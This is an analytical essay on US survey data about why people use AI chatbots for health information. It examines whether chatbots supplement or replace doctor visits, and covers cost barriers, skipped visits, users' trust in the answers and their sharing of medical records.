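Gallup gave recent users a list of reasons for using AI and asked for a yes or no to each. The most common reasons were wanting quick answers (71%), wanting additional information (71%) and curiosity about what AI would say (67%). Many preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor (59%) or after seeing one (56%), and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. Fewer people cited the cost of a visit, trouble getting one or bad experiences with providers.

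The percentages for the twelve listed reasons add up to 483%, so the average recent user said yes to nearly five of them. Some of those answers explain little, such as wanting additional information, which is true of almost anyone who asks a question. The figure for curiosity is more informative because it suggests that many people were partly trying out a new tool, a reason that may fade as chatbots become familiar.

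KFF (2026) asked 458 people who had used AI for health in the past year which of their reasons were major and which were minor. Wanting quick or immediate information was a major reason for 65%. The next most common major reasons were looking things up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately (36%) and receiving test results before being able to discuss them with a provider (28%). Speed ranked first, or tied for first, in both polls, although they asked about reasons differently.

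The 42% who wanted help outside business hours are harder to classify. A parent who asks about a rash at ten in the evening may do so because the clinic is closed or because the children are asleep. West Health lists this reason under "access barriers", a heading that respondents never saw. Counting it there means that at least 42% of recent users had an access problem. Without it, the most common access reason is lack of time to make an appointment, at 21%.

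Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional health made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night. They suggest that people ask more emotional questions then because they have more time to reflect and professional help is harder to reach. In a YouGov poll, 37% of Americans named availability at any time as AI's biggest advantage for health information. People with a regular doctor may value that too.

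Among recent users, 69% of those aged 18 to 29 said they preferred to research before seeing a doctor, compared with 43% of those 65 and older. Gallup does not report how many people were in each group. But even with only 200 in each, the center's minimum for displaying results, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points, well below the 26-point gap.

### Whether AI mostly supplements care

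West Health and Gallup both conclude that people mainly use AI to supplement their care, not to replace it. None of the published questions was about whether people used it that way. The conclusion rests largely on two answers about research, the first of which is "I prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor." Someone who said yes had used AI in the past 30 days partly because of that preference. They may already have had an appointment, or they may have read the AI's answer and decided they didn't need one.

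Later accounts described the preference as something people did. Raynes and Maese's summary says 59% of users were "researching before doctor visits". Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, cite the poll as evidence that about six in ten users research conditions with AI "prior to a medical consultation". Their own study at Google shows why the difference matters. All its participants had said they wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit, but two weeks later, only 59 of 95 follow-up responses came from people who had seen a clinician in the meantime. Some of the others may have had later appointments.

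West Health also reports that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". This appears to be the share who answered no when asked whether AI advice had kept them from seeing a provider in the past 30 days. That share would include people who didn't see a provider because they had no reason to, such as a healthy person who asked AI for a running plan.

In KFF's survey, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. The margins of error are about 6 and 8 percentage points, respectively. Not following up isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since many questions don't need a doctor, and people who ask AI to explain a diagnosis have already seen a doctor.

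KFF's results by age give more reason to doubt that everyone in Gallup's 59% went on to see a doctor. KFF found that 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health, and that 21% had done so without following up. That means only about four in ten of these young users followed up, compared with 58% of users of all ages. Yet in Gallup's survey, young users were the most likely to say they preferred to research before seeing a doctor. Young people tend to be healthier and may need a doctor less, which makes it riskier to assume that a visit followed the research.

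There is good evidence that many people who use AI for health also see doctors. While the West Health survey was under way, Gallup ran a separate poll on where people get medical advice, published in *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*. In that poll, 73% turned to professionals at a practice they regularly visited and 16% to AI. Gallup grouped respondents by the sources they used. The group that frequently consulted AI chatbots, a quarter of all adults, also used doctors and established medical websites.

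Most adults see doctors, though, so most AI users would too, even if their use of AI had nothing to do with their care. Questions about specific uses are more helpful. The table shows how common several uses were among people who used AI for health. The KFF and Pew Research Center figures are shares of all adults divided by the share who used AI for health (physical health, in KFF's case), so they could be off by a few points.

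| Use of AI | West Health, past 30 days | KFF, past year, physical health only | Pew Research Center, ever, chatbots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 58% | 93%, including general information about conditions | 74% |
| Test results or other medical information | 44% | 66%, including diagnoses | 59% |
| A diagnosis | 38%, including any medical condition | – | 65%, from a doctor |
| Preparing for a visit | about 22% | – | – |
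| Deciding whether to see a doctor | – | 55% | 44% |

The best support for calling AI a "supplement" to professional care is Pew's finding that about two thirds of people who use chatbots for health have used them to learn more about a diagnosis they had received from a doctor. Gallup's survey also supports this description. In it, 44% of recent users had asked about medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, which usually comes from a provider.

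In both polls that asked about it, people also commonly used AI to decide whether to see a doctor. This use can be classified only after the person decides, because AI came before care if they book an appointment but may have replaced a visit if they stay home. Gallup's list of topics did not include this use.

### Two users who did both

The same person can use AI both before and after seeing a doctor. For the Associated Press, Swenson and Sanders interviewed Rakesia Wilson, a 39-year-old assistant principal in Theodore, Alabama, who had recently used AI to understand lab results after seeing an endocrinologist. Wilson also asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off work for a doctor's appointment or can be monitored. Wilson works up to 70 hours a week and said there isn't always time for an appointment about something that seems minor.

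Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Mesquite, Texas, takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about the symptoms they cause instead of calling the doctor. Davis typically consults it before scheduling an appointment and said it helps show whether "something's serious or not". Although this is research before seeing a doctor, Davis may not schedule a visit if the answer is reassuring.

Gallup's questions allow for this kind of overlap. Anywhere from none to all of the 14% of recent users who said AI had kept them from a visit could also be among the 59% who preferred to research first, and the published tables do not show how many were. The two percentages therefore do not divide users into a large group who supplement their care and a small group who replace it.

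Kim, Parkhouse and Leung (2026), in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, had the same problem categorizing 291 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for a health concern. People used AI before care, to prepare for care, after care and in place of care, and a single post could fit several of these categories. One person had left an emergency room without knowing what to do next, then used ChatGPT both to understand the tests and to organize further care. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of all users, so the study shows the range of uses but not how common each one is.

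Some uses of AI neither supplement a doctor's visit nor replace one. Nutrition and exercise was the most common topic, and few people would otherwise have asked a doctor about high-protein dinners. The survey does show that recent users cited speed, curiosity and their own research as reasons for using AI far more often than they reported skipping a visit because of it.

### A better search engine and better questions

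Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, sees much of this as a continuation of the old habit of searching the web. He told the Associated Press that AI is like "a better entry portal into web search", because people get a summary instead of combing through 10 to 30 links. That fits much of what the survey measured, since 55% of recent users had used AI within a web search. It fits Davis less well, because a person who tells ChatGPT how they feel and asks whether it is serious wants a judgment about their own case, which a list of links doesn't provide.

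Bobby Mukkamala, an ear, nose and throat doctor who heads the American Medical Association, welcomes patients who arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI. But he called it "an assistant but not an expert" and said physicians need to stay involved. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 47% of users said AI had helped them feel more confident talking with a provider, which gives some indirect support to his view that AI can improve patients' questions. Gallup did not ask providers whether the questions had improved.

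Tan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's design affects how well it prepares people to see a doctor. They randomly assigned users of Google's health app to an ordinary chatbot or to one that collected background, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. Of those who used the structured version, 81% felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 67% of those who used the ordinary one. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether using one is better than preparing without AI. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with those of clinicians who reviewed the same conversations, so feeling well prepared is weak evidence of good preparation.

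*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Researchers randomly offered some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments and compared them with patients who weren't offered it. Doctors found the patients who had prepared with AI easier to communicate with and clearer about their symptoms, much as Mukkamala described. But patients with access were less satisfied, found the conversation less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Several of these survey estimates are imprecise.

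Access to the chatbot also changed the care patients received, although only 17% of those offered it used it. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. In the conversation logs, the chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended tests without reservations about 95% of the time, which may explain both changes.

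## Cost, access and the visits that were not made

Some recent users also told Gallup they used AI because of trouble with ordinary medical care. According to West Health, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to pay for one. Also, 21% did not have time to make an appointment, and 16% could not access a doctor or other provider. Some reasons were more personal, with 21% having felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past and 18% too embarrassed to talk to a person.

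Gallup's projection implies about 100 million recent users, so each percentage point of them is roughly a million adults. About 27 million people therefore used AI in a single month at least partly because they did not want to pay for a visit.

The six percentages add up to 117%, so some people must have given more than one of these reasons. West Health does not report how many gave at least one, but the share must be at least 27% and is probably much higher. Saying yes to an obstacle such as cost also doesn't mean it was decisive, because the same person could say yes to curiosity.

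In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. These are presumably shares of recent users, since only they were asked the question, although both published accounts refer to "adults". Neither account gives the number of people in each bracket, but even with only 200 in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, far less than the 30-point gap.

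### How common these obstacles are

The same respondents answered the center's questions about affordability. In *U.S. Adults' Ability to Afford Healthcare at a Five-Year Low*, Maese sorts them into three groups. The 49% of adults who are "Cost Secure" can get good care at a price they can afford, and could recently pay for the visits and medicines they needed. Another 41% are "Cost Insecure", who lack access to such care or recently could not pay for one of the two. The remaining 10%, the "Cost Desperate", lack access and could not pay for visits or medicines.

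By this measure, one in five people in households earning $180,000 or more were not Cost Secure. Only 2% of recent users in that bracket turned to AI because they could not pay. These results are compatible because someone who has paid every bill still counts as Cost Insecure if they lack access to quality, affordable care.

Long waits for appointments are a more common obstacle to care than any of the six in the AI survey. West Health-Gallup's *Taking the Pulse of Healthcare in America* reports that they prevented or delayed necessary care for 55% of adults in the past year. Gallup's 2025 state-by-state survey put the figure at 53%, and another 25% said that not knowing how to find a provider had prevented or delayed care. West Health-Gallup also reports that three in ten adults skipped a recommended procedure, test or evaluation in the past year because they could not afford it.

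By comparison, the 16% of recent users who turned to AI because they could not access a provider make up only about 6% of adults. Part of the difference is that the AI question covered one month instead of a year, and that people can delay care even when they have access to it. Still, the figures suggest that most people who have trouble getting care do not respond by turning to AI.

Gallup has answers about both AI use and affordability from the same 5,660 people, so it could examine the connection directly. For example, it could report whether Cost Desperate respondents used AI more than others or were more likely to skip a visit because of it. Neither the release on AI nor the one on affordability does this.

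The survey also ended before the enhanced federal subsidies for insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act expired, so it does not capture a large change in costs. Maese reports that premiums have since risen by about 20%. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (January 2026) suggested that the loss of the subsidies could lead more uninsured and underinsured people to rely on chatbots. Gallup's figures can serve as a baseline for testing that prediction.

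### The 14% who did not see a provider

Gallup asked recent users whether there was a time in the past 30 days when, because of information or advice from AI, they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they otherwise would have seen. The only listed answers were yes and no. Raynes and Maese report that 14% said yes and project this to 14 million people, which is about 5% of all adults.

With 2,407 respondents and a design effect of 2.6, the margin of error is

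1.96 × √(2.6 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 2,407) ≈ 0.022, or ±2.2 points.

The share is therefore between about 12% and 16%, or roughly 12 to 16 million people if recent users were about 40% of adults. This range accounts only for sampling error. Mistaken answers could matter just as much, because most people had no skipped visit to report. If 3% of those without one said yes by mistake, the true share would be about 11%. They might have remembered a visit they skipped two months earlier or missed the word "otherwise".

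The 14 million figure is a count of people. Someone who skipped three appointments in the month is counted once, so the number of skipped visits could be higher. Multiplying the figure by 12 would not give a yearly total, because the same people may skip visits month after month.

The share who skipped a visit equals the share who used AI because they could not pay for one, but the two figures come from different questions, and the groups may overlap very little. Someone who cannot afford a doctor, or who lives hours from the nearest clinic, would not "otherwise" have seen one, so they would answer no to the question about skipped visits if they read it literally.

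West Health discusses both groups under a heading about people who "turn to AI in place of a provider". Those who said yes to the question about forgone visits could have seen a provider but didn't because of what they learned from AI. Those who could not pay or could not find a provider may have had no visit to give up. The 14% therefore undercounts the people who used AI in place of a doctor, if that includes those who couldn't get a visit.

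### The claim that 84% still saw a provider

The 84% of recent users who West Health says "still saw a healthcare provider" is almost certainly the share who answered no to this question. The 84% and the 14% add up to 98%, leaving 2% for people who skipped the question. The 84% would therefore include people who had no need of a provider that month and people who needed one but stayed away because of the cost.

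A KFF poll shows how unlikely the literal reading is. It found that 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year. For West Health's claim to be true, more than 80% of recent users would have had to see a provider in a single month. People who use AI for health may have more medical concerns than average, but probably not that many more.

Raynes and Maese's article for Gallup omits the claim. The answers do support the narrower statement that 84% of recent users did not report skipping a visit because of AI. It is unknown how many of them saw a provider.

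### Whether the skipped visits mattered

Gallup did not ask why people had wanted to see a provider, what advice they got from AI or what happened next. A skipped visit could have been for a minor cold or for chest pain. Some visits may only have been delayed, since someone who stayed home in early December might have seen a doctor in January, after returning the questionnaire. Some respondents would also have answered too soon to know whether staying home had harmed them.

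The answers also depend on how well people can judge what they would have done without AI. A person who felt better after two days may credit the chatbot for a decision they would have made anyway. Many would have searched the web instead, and an ordinary page about sore throats might also have reassured them enough to skip the visit.

Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, asked more specifically whether people in Poland had ever given up a visit because an AI response suggested that the problem did not need one. They recruited 1,044 adults, mainly through Instagram. Among 428 people who had used AI before a visit and said they had not told a doctor about it, 235 said they had never skipped a visit for this reason. The others had skipped one, could not remember or preferred not to answer. An Instagram sample cannot show how common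 this is among Poles in general, and the question had no time limit. Wójcik and colleagues also caution that a skipped visit does not show that the person needed care or was harmed by going without it.

AI advice can also lead people to see a doctor. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of health consumers in Saudi Arabia, 22.3% had postponed a visit to a physician because AI reassured them, and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. Gallup published no question about visits that people made because of AI, so its survey cannot show whether AI reduced the total number of visits. The number of people who made a visit because of AI could be similar to the 14 million who skipped one, or even larger.

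The West Health-Gallup survey came closest to measuring benefit when it asked users whether AI had ever helped them avoid an unnecessary medical test or procedure. Of those users, 19% said yes, 64% said no and 17% were not sure. If the 19% are right, AI saved them money and perhaps some discomfort. But the respondents decided what was unnecessary, and a person who skips a scan usually does not find out what it would have shown. It's also unclear how many had discussed the decision with a doctor.

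In the hospital experiment in China, however, Chen and colleagues found that access to a chatbot before an appointment led to more diagnostic tests. They estimate that for patients who used it, the chance of having a test rose by about 16 percentage points. Some users may well avoid a test because of AI while the average user has more tests, so the 19% does not show that AI reduces testing overall.

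### Follow-up and decisions in other polls

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of those who used AI for physical health in the past year did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. For mental health, the share was 58%. These groups make up about 12% and 9% of all adults, compared with about 5% who had forgone a visit in Gallup's survey.

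KFF's figures are higher partly because they cover a year, but mostly because KFF did not ask whether people would otherwise have seen a health professional, or whether AI was the reason they did not. Its 42% includes people whose question needed no doctor and people who wanted an appointment but could not get one, and Gallup would not count either group as having forgone a visit.

Among adults under 30, 28% had used AI for mental health and 16% had done so without following up. About 57% of these young users therefore did not follow up, almost the same share as among users of all ages. Young adults are more likely to have used AI for mental health without seeing anyone mainly because more of them use it for mental health. For physical health, though, young users were less likely than others to follow up.

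KFF also asked users whether trouble affording or getting care was a major reason for using AI. The answers varied widely by age and income.

| Major reason for using AI for health | All users | Under 30 | 50 and older | Income under $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford the cost of seeing a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| No regular provider, or could not get an appointment | 18% | 38% | 6% | 25% |

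Only 458 people in KFF's poll had used AI for health, so each of these subgroups is small and its percentages could be off by about ten points. But the difference in access between young and older users is too large to be due to chance, and it fits Maese's finding that 32% of adults under 30 were Cost Secure, compared with 61% of those 65 and older.

These obstacles also lead some people to social media for health advice. In a later KFF poll, nearly one in five of those who used it this way cited difficulty accessing or affording care, close to the shares for AI. People who cannot easily see a doctor seem to use whatever free sources they have.

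The highest figure for not consulting a medical professional comes from Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which reports that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting one. The center commissioned the poll from the research firm SSRS, which surveyed 1,007 adults between January 16 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points.

The 51% is unlikely to be a share of all adults. Five weeks later, KFF found that only 32% of adults had used AI for health in the past year, and most of its respondents came from the same SSRS panel. Ohio State's release also says that 62% use AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, without limiting this to people who use AI for health. *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the 62% as a share of those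 users. The 51% probably has a similar base, which would make it about 16% of all adults, using KFF's count of users.

The release does not define an "important health decision", which might include starting a diet or stopping a blood pressure medicine. Making a decision without a professional also doesn't necessarily mean giving up a visit, because many people would never have made an appointment to discuss a diet.

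### A danger, a saving or the only help available

Doctors who worry about these figures say chatbots lack information about the patient. Ravi Tripathi, chief health informatics officer at Ohio State's medical center, said he would be "really concerned" about a patient who follows AI's advice, because it "doesn't understand your story". He recommends using AI to explain test results and prepare questions, and leaving the final plan to the care team.

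Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, gave *Newsweek* an example of how someone using AI could miss a serious condition even if it never advised them to stay home. A person who asks which supplements help with constant tiredness will probably get a list of iron, B12 and vitamin D, but may not be told to check for thyroid problems, anemia, sleep apnea or depression. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, also reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that medical advice from ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A single allegation cannot show how often such things happen.

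The opposite view is that many visits are unnecessary and that skipping them saves money and time. If Rakesia Wilson, the assistant principal whom Swenson and Sanders interviewed, is right that an ailment is minor, she doesn't miss work and someone else can have the appointment. That helps in a country where more than half of adults say long waits have delayed or prevented care.

Both views can be correct. Suppose 99% of the 14 million people who skipped a visit were right to do so. The other 1% would still be 140,000 people in a month who needed a provider and did not see one. The actual percentage is unknown and depends on how well chatbots recognize an emergency. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

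For people who could not have seen a doctor anyway, the relevant comparison is between AI advice and no advice. According to OpenAI figures reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), people in underserved rural communities send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week, and seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Users also send nearly two million messages a week about health insurance, including claims, billing and plan comparisons, so some are asking for help with costs. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product as filling a gap, and a message sent at night does not prove that the sender could not get help elsewhere. But for someone without a doctor, imperfect advice may be better than none, especially if it persuades them to go to an emergency room when they should.

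Joe Daly, a global managing partner at Gallup, said that some Americans may be using AI instead of going to the doctor, but that many see it as a complement that helps them understand symptoms and diagnoses. Tim Lash, president of the West Health Policy Center, was less worried about the speed of AI than that "health systems may move too slowly to guide its use". Two months later, West Health quoted Lash on the same survey's affordability results, saying that millions of Americans "are being priced out of healthcare". Guidance on using AI would not make a visit affordable for them, though it would help people who can choose between a chatbot and a doctor.

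Raynes and Maese leave open whether and when AI can appropriately substitute for some healthcare interactions. To answer that, researchers would need to follow people after they used AI and check their medical records.

### Studies that looked at visits

Few studies connect AI use with visits, and each leaves out something important. In September 2026, Hutnyan wrote in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that "next to nothing" is known about patients who use general-purpose chatbots to supplement their care.

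Chen and colleagues have the strongest design, because they randomly assigned access to the chatbot and used the hospital's records. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments overall, and access made no measurable difference to that rate.

However, only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so any effect on users would be diluted in the full group. With about 6,200 appointments in each group, chance could produce a difference of up to 0.9 percentage points in missed appointments. The chatbot could therefore have kept about one user in twenty from attending without the experiment clearly detecting it. The experiment also included only patients who had already booked, on average about a day ahead. Someone in Gallup's survey who was reassured by a chatbot may never have booked, and the experiment could not observe such people.

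Chen and colleagues found that patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks of their appointment. The result was only marginally significant, and the researchers note that it may reflect a change in when people seek care rather than better health. Total spending per visit did not change, because lower spending on medicines offset higher spending on tests.

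Wu, Bao and Sharda (2026), in *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays*, report a much larger effect from a different use of AI. After an electronic health record system added a language model to its messaging, hospital visits fell by 12.5% and the median time patients spent in hospital rose by 12.2%. They attribute this to AI-assisted messages resolving simple problems, so that the patients who still came in had more serious ones. This supports the idea that some visits are avoidable. But unlike a messaging system inside a healthcare organization, a public chatbot usually has no access to a patient's records and no connection to their doctor.

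Mental health research is closer to how people use AI on their own, but it relies on their memories. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, about how often they had visited doctors, therapists and emergency departments in the past six months. Because it surveyed them only once, it cannot establish whether Ash changed how often they went.

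*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that respondents who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), after adjustment for other characteristics. One might expect the opposite if chatbots mostly replaced doctors. But people in distress are more likely to seek help of every kind, so some of these young people might have seen a physician more often without a chatbot.

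## Whether users trusted the answers and shared their medical records

Raynes and Maese report that 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of health information from AI, including only 4% who strongly trusted it. Another 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. The 33% and 34% figures each have a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the survey cannot show whether trust or distrust was more common.

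According to West Health-Gallup's data site, the question was how much people "trust or distrust the accuracy" of health information and advice from AI tools or chatbots. It was about AI in general, not the tool a person used or the answers they got. Someone who is happy with ChatGPT might still choose "somewhat distrust" after seeing a silly AI summary in a web search.

Gallup asked the whole sample this question, but the two published accounts report only recent users' answers, so they do not show whether people who use AI for health trust it more than those who don't.

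### Why KFF found twice as much trust

A few months later, KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year trusted it to provide reliable health information. Of those who had used it for mental health, 62% trusted it on that subject. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap with Gallup's 33%.

The results probably differ because the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. The surveys were at most four months apart, and opinion probably didn't change that quickly. OpenAI announced a health version of its chatbot in that period (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026), but didn't begin the general US launch until July.

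| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October–December 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | Trust or distrust in the accuracy of AI health information | 33% trust, 33% neither, 34% distrust |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical health in the past year | Trust in AI to provide reliable health information | 69% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
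| Pew, October 2025 | Got health information from chatbots, even rarely | Accuracy of that information | 18% highly accurate, 58% somewhat, 23% not too or not at all |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | Helpfulness of that information | 47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat, 5% not too or not at all |

Gallup offered five answers, with "neither trust nor distrust" in the middle, and a third of recent users chose it. KFF's scale appears to have had no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side. This difference matters a great deal, but it cannot easily account for the whole gap in reported trust. Trust in Gallup's survey would have been about 50% if the middle group had split evenly, and 66% even if everyone in it had leaned toward trust.

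The wording probably matters too. A person can think a chatbot's information is reliable on the whole and still doubt its details, and "a fair amount" of trust also leaves room for doubt. The cutoff makes a large difference in Pew's accuracy ratings, where 18% of users rated the information highly accurate but 76% rated it at least somewhat accurate.

The groups also differ. KFF's 69% describes the 29% of adults who said they had sought physical health advice from an AI tool or chatbot. Gallup's recent users seem to be about 40% of adults and include people who had only read AI summaries in web searches or checked a wearable device. Some of them might have told KFF that they had not used AI for health at all, a group in which KFF found that only 18% trusted it.

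A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose Gallup's recent users consisted of KFF's 29% of adults, with 69% trusting AI, and another 11% of adults, with 18% trusting it. Trust in the combined group would be

(29 × 0.69 + 11 × 0.18) / 40 ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

That result would match Gallup's only if two fifths of those who trusted AI and about a quarter of those who didn't had chosen the middle answer. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by asking the same people both questions.

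The difference in time frames, however, should have made trust lower in KFF's poll than in Gallup's. KFF's past-year group includes people who tried a chatbot, found it unreliable and stopped using it months ago, while Gallup's recent users had all used AI within the past month.

KFF's figures imply that about a third of all adults trusted AI for health information in early 2026, since 69% of the 29% who used it and 18% of the rest add up to 33%. Gallup's figure is also 33%, but it is a share of recent users. In KFF's 2024 poll, 29% of adults trusted chatbots for health information, so trust among all adults seems to have grown much less than use.

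### Acting on advice without fully trusting it

Raynes and Maese conclude from the 4% that many Americans are making healthcare decisions without full confidence in the information. The trust question alone cannot support that conclusion, because many of the questions users ask AI, such as those about diet and exercise, hardly involve healthcare decisions.

People who skipped a visit made up 14% of recent users, and only 4% of recent users strongly trusted AI, so at least 10%, or roughly 10 million people, skipped a visit without strongly trusting it. They may still have trusted it somewhat, since the third of users who trusted AI at least somewhat is large enough to include everyone who skipped a visit. Gallup has both answers from the same people and could publish how they overlap.

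It can be reasonable to use a source you only half trust. A patient who gets a chatbot's warning that two medicines interact can quickly check it with a pharmacist instead of relying on the chatbot. The harm a mistake could do also matters. Bad advice about stretching may waste an afternoon, while bad advice about stopping a blood thinner could kill someone. A single question about trust can't show that the same person might sensibly follow a chatbot's advice on stretching without checking it but refuse to follow its advice on blood thinners.

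Other people may have no better source of advice. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. Digital Health Insights' *Polls show consumers know AI in healthcare is more convenient than accurate* (2026) concludes from the Pew and Gallup polls that people use AI despite their doubts because of problems with cost, access and quality of care. That fits some users, but recent users in Gallup's survey cited speed and curiosity far more often.

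It is unclear how many people check what AI tells them. *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), a poll by the medical reference publisher Merck Manuals, found that nine in ten people who had used AI for medical information said they took steps to check it. Merck Manuals markets itself as a trusted place to do that checking, and "steps" could mean anything from a second search to a call to a doctor. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are.

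KFF's May 2026 poll suggests regular checking is much less common, but its questions were about social media. Of those who used social media for health information, 36% verified it with a doctor or other professional at least most of the time, and 35% consulted another online source that often. KFF's summary says few "social media and AI users" validate what they read, but it gives no such figures for AI.

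*Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a later Gallup survey in which over half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home doesn't get that review unless they also see a doctor.

### What users thought the advice did for them

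In Gallup's survey, 46% of users said AI had helped them feel more confident talking with a provider or asking questions, 22% said it had helped them catch a health issue earlier, and 11% said it had recommended something they thought was unsafe. The full answers are on West Health-Gallup's data site, where the confidence figure is 47%.

| Has an AI tool or chatbot ever… | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
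| Helped you feel more confident with a provider | 47% | 39% | 15% |
| Helped you catch a health issue earlier | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Recommended something you thought was unsafe | 11% | 68% | 20% |

Gallup reports the 11% as a share of people who used AI for health in the past 30 days, but the word "ever" means the unsafe advice could have come at any time. Someone who has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions since 2023 and got one answer that seemed dangerous counts the same as someone whose first answer seemed dangerous. The 11% is therefore neither a monthly rate nor the share of AI answers that are unsafe.

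Almost twice as many people were unsure whether they had received unsafe advice as said they had. It is hard to tell, because people usually ask about their health when they don't know the answer, and without that knowledge they often can't recognize bad advice. If 33% of users had received unsafe advice and a third of them noticed, the survey would show 11%, the same result as if only 11% had received it and all of them noticed.

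Users can also mistake safe advice for unsafe advice. For example, a patient who thinks it is unsafe to exercise with a bad back may count a chatbot's sound advice to keep moving as dangerous. So the true figure could be lower than 11%. The 11% also doesn't measure how many people came to harm, because people who notice that advice is unsafe have good reason not to follow it.

The 22% who said they caught a problem earlier had to guess when they would have found it without AI. Some are surely right, since a chatbot that tells someone with constant thirst to get a blood sugar test may well lead to an earlier diabetes diagnosis. But Gallup's list had no matching question about false alarms, so the published results can't show how many people worried about or paid to investigate a problem they didn't have.

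However, people are the best judges of whether they feel more confident with a doctor, even if the visit goes no better.

### Helpful answers and accurate answers

Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 47% of people who use chatbots for health information considered it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not helpful at all. Gallup asked recent users a similar question, but neither its report nor West Health's release includes the answers.

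KFF's results were similar. Of those who had used AI for physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, though only 19% were very satisfied. Only 69% trusted AI to be reliable, so at least 23% were satisfied without trusting it. Of those who had used AI for mental health, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied and 27% were very satisfied.

That combination makes sense if people judge an answer by more than its accuracy. An answer can help because it comes quickly, explains a medical term in plain language or calms someone down, even if it is wrong. A person who hears from a chatbot that a changing mole is harmless will find the answer helpful that evening, and may learn only months later that it wasn't true.

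Even waiting to see what happens is an unreliable way to judge health advice. Colds, sore muscles and upset stomachs mostly get better whatever people do, so nearly any advice about them will seem to have worked. Advice to go to an emergency room may seem wrong afterward if a scan finds nothing, even if going was the right decision given the symptoms.

People who keep using AI for health advice are the ones who had good experiences with it, or thought they had. In Pew's June survey, 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. A poll of users therefore leaves out many of the most skeptical people, although some people use these tools despite their misgivings.

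In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from AI was true or false, compared with 80% for information from a doctor or other provider. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it less often or never (51%).

Frequent users may have learned to recognize mistakes, or they may just have grown comfortable with the way chatbots write. KFF measured their confidence, but measuring their ability to recognize mistakes would require a test with known right answers. Evaluating the advice itself requires comparing it with medical evidence or doctors' judgments, as several tests published in 2026 did.

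### Uploading records despite concerns about privacy

KFF found that 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. The people who uploaded it make up 13% of all adults, or about 34 million people. Among adults under 30, 19% had done so.

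People who had uploaded medical information were somewhat less concerned about privacy, but 65% were still concerned, including a quarter who were very concerned. By these figures, more than 20 million adults have shared medical information with an AI tool despite worrying about its privacy. KFF's sample included only around 190 people who had uploaded anything, so the 65% could be off by about nine points.

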